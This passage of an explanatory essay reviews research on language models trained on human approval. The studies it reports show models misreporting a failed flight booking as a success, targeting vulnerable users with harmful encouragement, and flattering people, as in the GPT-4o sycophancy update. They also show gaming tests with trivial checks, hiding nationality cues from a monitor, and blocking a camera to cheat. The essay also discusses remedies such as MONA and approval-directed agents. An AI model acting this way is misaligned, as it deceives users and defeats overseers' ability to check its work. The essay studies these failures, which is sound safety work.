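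Thirty-five people hired online then had three minutes to check each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
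| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The last two columns count only the problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare the same problems.

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards it argued consistently for its wrong answers, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer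 on these programs than on the original model's, so they didn't miss the errors through lack of effort.

The reward seems to have been responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But evaluators had only three minutes to check a claim about a passage of several thousand words, and they might have done better with more time. The programming result is also less direct evidence about human approval, because nobody rated the programs during training.

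### Manipulating the few who can be manipulated

Ordinary users usually tell a model more about themselves than paid evaluators do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what might happen if developers trained models on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had other language models play the users, partly because experimenting on real people would raise ethical problems.

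The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked with the simulated users and collected their ratings. Training then made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle began again. Within a few cycles the model was behaving badly. If a simulated user wanted to take drugs and rewarded support for the idea, it learned to encourage him. It learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. In another set of conversations, it tried to book a flight with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

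At first, bad behaviour could win over all the simulated users, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to 2 percent in the therapy-like conversations. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and sensible advice to nearly everybody else.

A model can win more approval by treating a few users differently than by treating everyone the same. Suppose two users in a hundred reward encouragement to take drugs and the other 98 punish it. Giving everyone sensible advice pleases 98 people and encouraging everyone pleases two, but a model that can tell the users apart can please all hundred. In the experiment, the model could do this using background details, such as a hint that a user was overdependent on the chatbot. The result held even when these users weren't described as gullible.

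Selective behaviour like this is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often gave the manipulative models about the same scores as the original model. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble those users' messages.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive, so a developer who looked for malicious plans in the reasoning might not find any. These justifications don't prove that the model had good intentions, because what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

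The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the study shows what training can do if even a few real people would reward such behaviour, but not how many would. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the original model.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

Companies have also trained models on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Training a chatbot with it increased these reactions by 28 percent in live tests. The training also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, so the team had to balance the new reward carefully against others.

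The best-known failure was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

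An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the older signals give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, and while the older signals still score the honest answer higher.

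OpenAI then tested the update. It did well on automated evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

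OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong with the model. As well as flattering people, it was endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

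The A/B test was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for getting thumbs-ups, and thumbs-ups were also one of the measures in the test. A president who reads only the newspapers he controls makes a similar mistake. The expert testers were closer to independent, but their opinions were harder to quantify.

It is less certain how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the problem. OpenAI says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the change. The two accounts are also somewhat hard to reconcile, because the first describes learning from thumbs-up ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models, while the second describes the reward signal as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at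 all was risky. More generally, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the evidence that this kind of training increases sycophancy mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the fault lies in the reward, the training method or how the two interact.

### What people reward

Training on approval would do less harm if people disliked being flattered by a machine. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models side with their users and how this affects people.

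Researchers gave 11 models more than 11,000 prompts, which were either requests for advice or descriptions of things people had done or meant to do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero on one set of prompts. That set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and it included only cases where the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the user in 51 percent of those cases.

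The forum result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because poor judgment could produce the same figure. In an earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to answer simply that the person was or wasn't at fault. A model that chose between those answers at random would have sided with the user about half the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a large set of statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature, although that figure excludes replies that took no clear position.

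In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others. They were 10 percent less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

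The agreeable and critical versions of the chatbot were both extreme, and the study had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. People who were told they were wrong might have rated the chatbot badly even if a neutral answer would have satisfied them. The study also measured only what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

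In another of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Researchers told some of them that the advice came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and thought the advice was worse, but it influenced their opinions just as much. Participants also often described the agreeable chatbots as objective or honest, which fits the earlier evidence that people tend not to recognise when they are being flattered.

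Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an automated system to search 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that might be disempowering. These were conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude sometimes told users they were right to think that conspirators were following them, or wrote all their messages to a romantic partner.

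Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which threatened to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. That would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Claude usually caused this by endorsing what the user already believed, and less often by outright invention. Users often asked for this endorsement and then built on it.

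Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average.

Ratings fell when there were signs that harm had actually occurred, but only for some kinds of harm. People who had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, often said they regretted it, and they gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

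These figures don't show that users preferred the disempowering answers to better ones, because they saw no alternatives. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. A user may have liked Claude's help with a letter and paid little attention to the bad advice that came with it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests likely to produce disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer to each. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers overall. So the preference model did little to discourage disempowering answers, though it didn't strongly favour them, as raw user ratings might have.

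### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, so their rates may not describe current models. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Models can evidently overcorrect, and needless criticism, like flattery, gives users an inaccurate assessment of their work.

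According to the same report, Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish a test from real use, although Anthropic has found only modest effects on its behaviour so far. If a model behaved better when it detected a test, a low sycophancy score would be weaker evidence of how it treats its users.

### What the models have managed to control

An AI can get undeserved approval by changing what people express without changing what they think. The clearest example in these systems looks harmless. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from a team that runs public chatbots, found that users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to favour such language. Users also tend to reward the final answer but not a useful question asked earlier, so the reward model learns to prefer giving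 long answers over asking questions.

A chatbot trained on such a signal could get more thumbs-ups by sounding as if the conversation were ending, even if users thought no better of its work. The team now uses these signals only to help rank candidate answers, not directly as a reward. In these studies, no model got praise by threatening people, as Nero did with soldiers in the audience.

There is stronger evidence that training can change the judges' opinions. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators believed more of the models' wrong answers after the models had been trained. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot's agreement changed people's opinions of themselves and of the chatbot, but the researchers had instructed it to agree. Those experiments show that flattery can change people's opinions, but not that a model learned to do this because it earned approval.

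Williams and colleagues came closest to showing a model that changes its judges so that they reward it more later. In one set of conversations, a simulated user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. If the user did it, he enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made him much more likely to go ahead. But Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and the change in the user took only a couple of exchanges.

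They also tried training models to plan up to ten steps ahead, which in theory should reward manipulation more. These models became no more harmful than those trained to plan one or two steps ahead, but the training was unstable, so the result may reflect problems with the method more than the level of risk. No study here shows an AI gradually changing what real people want in order to earn their approval later.

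There is also little evidence of AI systems choosing who judges them. People who like an agreeable chatbot say they are more willing to return to it, so its critics might leave and the remaining audience might be friendlier. But that would be the users' choice, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone actually returned. None of these models added fake admirers to its audience either. Williams and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others in which models progressed from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward, but only very rarely, and only after a series of training tasks that the researchers had designed to lead them towards it.

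## Ways to stop a powerful agent from controlling its judges

A powerful agent can choose its judges, change their opinions, control what they express, fake what it perceives or trigger its reward directly. Most remedies block only one or two of these routes, so an agent that still wants easy approval can try another. For example, a ruler who can no longer jail his critics might buy their newspaper.

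### Protecting what people say

Machiavelli devoted a chapter of *The Prince*, his handbook for rulers from about 1513, to flatterers. He thought a ruler could stop flattery only by letting people know that the truth wouldn't offend him, but that if everyone could tell him the truth, they would lose respect for him. So he advised the ruler to choose a few wise men and let only them speak frankly, and only about what he asks. The ruler should ask them often, and show his anger if he learns that one of them has hidden the truth.

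Because of this anger, a licensed adviser who knows that the treasury is nearly empty may lose his job by keeping quiet, whereas an ordinary courtier may lose his by speaking up. This works for the treasury because the ruler will find out when the money runs out. It works less well for something like Prendergast's harbour, whose true cost nobody ever learns.

The ruler also has to choose the right people. Machiavelli warned that counsellors will look after their own interests and that an unwise prince won't see through them. He concluded that good advice depends on the prince already being wise, so his remedy is least useful to unwise rulers, who need it most. A vain ruler might choose the kind of flatterer Plutarch described, who appears frank by criticising trivial things, such as the quality of the paper a work is written on.

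A ruler has to accept this remedy voluntarily, because nobody else can promise that he won't be angry. He has a good reason to, since he will probably make fewer mistakes. But each frank conversation is unpleasant, and he can end the arrangement whenever he likes. His advisers know this, and if he dismisses one after an unwelcome report, the others will be more careful about what they tell him.

A secret ballot protects people even when the ruler won't tolerate criticism. Irina, the ministry clerk who praises him in public, can vote against him without his finding out. But she has to believe that the ballot is secret, and a rumour about a camera in the polling booth could frighten her as much as a real one. Secrecy also can't help her if the ballot lists only the ruler's candidates, as in Ceaușescu's Romania, and it doesn't correct propaganda that voters believe.

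### Judges the ruler can't dismiss

Some countries limit a ruler's choice of who judges him by making courtroom judges, auditors and similar officials hard to remove. If an auditor has a fixed ten-year term, for example, she can publish the true cost of the president's new harbour, and he can't promptly replace her with a friend who admires it.

If a leader can't fire the official who judges him, he can still wait until her term ends and then appoint a friend. He could also cut her budget or get parliament to abolish her office. And job security doesn't protect her opinions, so he might win her over with the same propaganda that persuades everyone else.

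Ballots and protected jobs can constrain a ruler who dislikes them, but only while he lacks the power to abolish them. To dismiss an auditor, he needs a clerk to stop her salary and a guard to keep her out of the building, and either might refuse because the order is illegal.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that what he calls Approval Reward leads people to take pride in following social norms even when nobody is watching, and to shun those who break them. He contrasts this with the common attitude among designers of cryptocurrency systems of treating every participant as a possible thief. He thinks it would be hopeless to run a whole government and economy that way.

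If he is right, the auditor's protection depends partly on ordinary officials wanting their friends and colleagues to think well of them. A ruler could weaken that protection by making obedience to himself more admired than obedience to the law, or by needing fewer officials. An AI that could do the work of clerks and guards itself wouldn't need people who might refuse its orders out of conscience.

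### Evidence on dissent

A ruler has more reason to protect critics if their criticism improves his decisions. The research on this is mostly about small groups without a ruler. Much of it compares real disagreement with a devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the majority whatever he privately thinks. Like Machiavelli's adviser, a devil's advocate has permission to object, but he may not believe his objections.

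*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed a problem freely. In a hidden profile, each member knows something the others don't, so the group must pool its knowledge to find the best option. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which might make their decisions harder to carry out.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing choice. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Some groups agreed at the start and others didn't, and some had a devil's advocate. The tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

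The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had long doubted that people can fake useful dissent. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she argues that good decisions need real disagreement. She describes a test at Berkeley that compared groups of four with no dissent, real dissent or a devil's advocate, while keeping the arguments the same. An experiment with 201 employees and managers supports her on one point, since real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that favoured what they already believed.

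The benefits are less clear in companies. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), an analysis of 78 articles about disagreement over strategy, describes four decades of findings as inconsistent. Disagreement may bring out useful information but also make managers fight.

None of these experiments protected a subordinate from a boss and then measured whether the boss made better decisions. See and colleagues found that powerful people make less use of advice, so a ruler could guarantee his advisers' safety and still ignore what they say.

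### Asking the judge before changing him

A capable AI might change what its judges think even if they remain free to speak. One proposed remedy is to let the judges approve or reject a plan based on what they think now, before the plan can affect them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called AIs that work this way approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the procedure with an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after a few hours' thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself.

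Suppose Arthur considers brainwashing Hugh into an adoring fan. Arthur judges the plan by what Hugh would think of it today, and Hugh would be horrified, even though he would be delighted once brainwashed. In the earlier toy calculation, reshaping Hugh raised the AI's total in the long run because his later approval counted towards it. Arthur doesn't count later approval, so planning further ahead gives him no reason to brainwash Hugh.

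Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage than they would in an AI with a fixed goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will probably do careless work, and Hugh can notice and correct this. An AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

A lot still depends on how Hugh rates actions. Christiano gives the example of a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, although he expects Hugh to know for certain. If Hugh gives the correct choice 1 and the wrong choice 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has one of 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate driving onto a collapsing bridge at −1,000, the expected rating for driving is

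0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01,

and Arthur waits.

Arthur could also change Hugh through a series of small steps. Hugh might approve of hearing slightly less criticism today and, once he is used to that, approve of hearing even less next month. Christiano sees Hugh's ability to approve of changes to himself as an advantage, because some of them will make him wiser. But Arthur's procedure relies on Hugh to recognise which ones.

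Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like approval-directed agents. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he imagines a man, Alex, who admires Hugh and would love his approval. Hugh prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and is sure it would work. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines how appalled Hugh would be by it, and the plan becomes unpleasant. Hugh's imagined disapproval counts against the plan before Alex can deceive him.

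Alex might do it anyway if he had a strong enough reason. A reader of the essay also suggested that Alex may have scruples for a less admirable reason, that Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out. Those scruples would probably disappear if Alex became powerful enough not to need Hugh. Byrnes replied to another reader that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. A few such people are enough to show that a brain can work this way, but not how to build an AI that does.

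Byrnes takes two difficulties from Demski. The first is that no real person could check all the AI's plans. Byrnes says that even a person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful AIs would have to do many years' worth of work. The AI would therefore need a learned stand-in for Hugh, which may come to differ from him. If the stand-in approved of something that would disgust the real Hugh, the AI would go ahead. One reader asked what would correct an imagined judge who had drifted away from what is good. Byrnes said he had no plan yet for making such an AI safe.

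The second difficulty is that the stand-in may not understand the plans. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and wonders whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh has no idea what that means, so neither does an accurate copy of him. The AI could drop every plan that Hugh wouldn't understand, but then it would be much less useful. More generally, Christiano writes that Arthur does only what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions are. Christiano hopes to raise the limit by giving the imagined Hugh more time, assistants and computers.

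### Removing the reward for influence

Another approach is to score the AI in a way that doesn't reward it for influencing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few of us would want to write down the correct beliefs for an AI to promote, but we may still want it not to manipulate what people believe.

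This method gives the AI credit only for the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. The designers estimate how that part would have developed if the AI had taken a default action, and use the estimate to calculate the AI's score.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. Now suppose the designers calculate the score as though the person were still on the path. The short path is then blocked whether or not the agent pushes anyone, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent will use the short path. (It has no wish to help, because the method only removes a motive for harm.)

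Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method in a simulation of an article recommender. The simulated users became more interested in whatever subjects they saw, and the method treated their preferences as delicate. It slowed the change in their preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. It didn't stop the change, and even completely random recommendations caused some.

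The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are what the researchers call stable, meaning that an AI that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to damage them by accident. But a regular reader who gets accurate recommendations for one kind of article may develop narrower tastes even if the system gains nothing from it. The researchers say that stability is hard to prove.

If an AI wanted Hugh's approval, its designers could treat his opinions as delicate and score the AI by what he would have thought without its influence. The AI would then gain nothing by brainwashing him, but it would also gain nothing by showing him, with a good argument, that he had misjudged the flood barrier. The designers would also have to estimate what Hugh would have thought. Experiments alone can reveal this only for effects one step ahead, so for later effects the designers would need a simulation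 or further assumptions. The estimate seems much harder to make for a person who talks to the AI every day than for a pedestrian on a path.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent schemes that need several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an AI to choose each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow:

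r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

This encourages useful planning, but it also rewards an AI for doing something now that will let it cheat later. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the AI to care only about

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the first action will be in the future. The AI can still learn to lay foundations before it builds a house, because the overseer can see why foundations matter. It doesn't learn to prepare a trick that will pay off on the third step, because the third step's reward doesn't affect how the training adjusts the first.

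The MONA paper proves that an ordinary agent, when it acts, has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result and the reward and approval for that step. A MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now.

They compared the two kinds of training on three tasks:

| Task | What ordinary training taught the AI | What MONA taught the AI |
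|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write a program that passes them | To write trivial tests and bad programs | To write more varied tests and better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without revealing nationality, then decide on the loan | To hint at nationality through the summary's tone | To decide without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in both boxes | To push in one box |

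The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model now far behind the best. In the programming task, the model got some reward for writing correct tests, even if they were too easy. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test used a list already in order, so its program could return the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the training reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that it hadn't written.

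In the loan task, the researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA model scored about that, and the model with ordinary training scored higher. The ordinary model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then based its decision on the tone. A monitor that checked the summaries didn't detect this. The evidence is weaker that the monitor caused the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used hints, apparently because it had avoided the subject even before this training.

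The camera task is closest to the problem of an AI that fakes what its judges perceive. Heath (2026) examined the original team's released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. An agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 percent. In a separate run, the original team started with an agent that always cheated and, using MONA, trained it to stop.

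These results come from a grid of sixteen squares, and the approval was calculated from the correct behaviour. Real overseers won't have such a calculation, so Heath replaced it with simple programs that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to good behaviour or cheating. His best run had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. He trained his agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. The agent could hardly push a box into a hole, so it may also have been unable to cheat, and the result isn't much evidence that learned approval is safe.

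The overseer also has to base its approval on whether an action looks sensible to it, not on how well the action turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from the loan model's summaries, the loan model learned to hint at nationality to that fixed model instead. A similar problem could arise if the overseer asked experts to bet on how well each action would turn out. The experts might notice the hint and predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve the action.

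MONA could prevent the slow reshaping of Hugh in the toy calculation, but not the flattery, which is rewarded immediately. The researchers say it doesn't solve sycophancy. MONA also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that no overseer would recognise, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers advised against using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring was enough for systems that weak. They intended it for systems that people can no longer evaluate well, but those are also the systems most likely to mislead an overseer in a single step.

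### Pride when nobody can object

All these remedies need a judge whom the agent hasn't corrupted, or at least a good model of one. Byrnes hopes that an AI could also take pride in being honest, much as Adam Smith hoped that people would want to deserve praise. Byrnes's imaginary pessimist and optimist disagree about whether that pride would last once nobody could catch the AI in a lie.

The optimist's example, Lee Kuan Yew, is a poor test of this even if the optimist has judged him correctly. The optimist admits that Lee never had absolute power, so some people could still oppose him, unlike an AI that no one could oppose.

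The optimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also suggests that, if people do need occasional contact with critics to stay decent, researchers could find out what in the brain causes this. The optimist thinks it might depend on a setting that programmers could change in an AI, but the pessimist doubts it.

Byrnes thinks such pride can survive, though not automatically, and that its survival depends mostly on how it began. He calls the two ways it can begin person-first and desire-first. On the person-first route, the AI takes up honesty because Hugh, whom it admires, likes honesty. The programmers have little control over which of Hugh's preferences the AI learns to satisfy. They could try to stop changing its motives while it was still earning approval by good means, but Byrnes doubts there would be such a stage, since he expects the AI to learn to seem honest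 before it learns to be honest.

On the desire-first route, Byrnes would start by giving the AI its own dislike of confusion and enjoyment of understanding things. That wouldn't make it honest, since a skilled liar also benefits from understanding the world. But the AI might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then want to be someone they would admire. A brainwashed Hugh's approval would disappoint it, because he would be badly confused.

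Byrnes thinks a second process may contribute. People who love something often feel that others must enjoy hearing about it. He used to explain this as a mistaken belief that other people share our tastes, but a clever AI would soon correct that mistake. He now suspects that the brain mixes up thoughts about our own enjoyment with thoughts about other people's, even when we know their tastes differ. This confusion might persist in a very intelligent AI, but he is still quite uncertain about how it works.

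He calls the AI he has in mind a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AIs and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He admits that this nearly describes himself, and that the idea probably appeals to him partly because it is familiar. He expects the plan to fail, and prefers it only because his other ideas seem worse. He worries, among other things, that such an AI could probably convince people of anything, including its mistakes.

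He would have the AI keep some desire for the approval of real people. The AI has to share its conclusions with them, and he thinks wanting their approval encourages respect for democratic fairness as well as flattery. He doesn't know how to balance the two motives.

### Whether to keep correcting the AI

The pessimist doubts that pride can do without real critics, mainly because of a dilemma about learning. Suppose Hugh labels examples of the AI's behaviour as honest or dishonest. The AI learns an immediate good or bad reaction to each kind, and these reactions influence what it wants to do. The programmers then have to decide whether it should keep learning from Hugh's labels.

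If it does, the labels will eventually fail, because the AI may invent technologies or arguments that Hugh can't judge. He will then label some deceptions as honest, and the AI will learn to feel good about them.

If the AI stops learning from Hugh, its old reactions may lose their meaning as its understanding changes. For example, it may have learned from conversations never to tell a person something false. Years later, it might be able to put a feeling directly into someone's brain. It could then make Hugh trust it without telling him anything, and its learned reaction against lying might not be triggered.

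Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but he leans towards letting the AI keep learning, as humans do when they revise their moral reactions throughout their lives. He also hopes, as his optimist did about social norms, that an AI that cared about honesty would protect it. An AI that only advised people could put off part of the problem, because it would start work before anyone had built the strangest new technologies. But it might still change its understanding a great deal just by thinking.

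If the AI keeps learning from Hugh, the quality of its conscience will depend on his judgment. If it had already learned to like flattering him, it would be learning honesty from someone whose judgment may have been distorted by years of its flattery.
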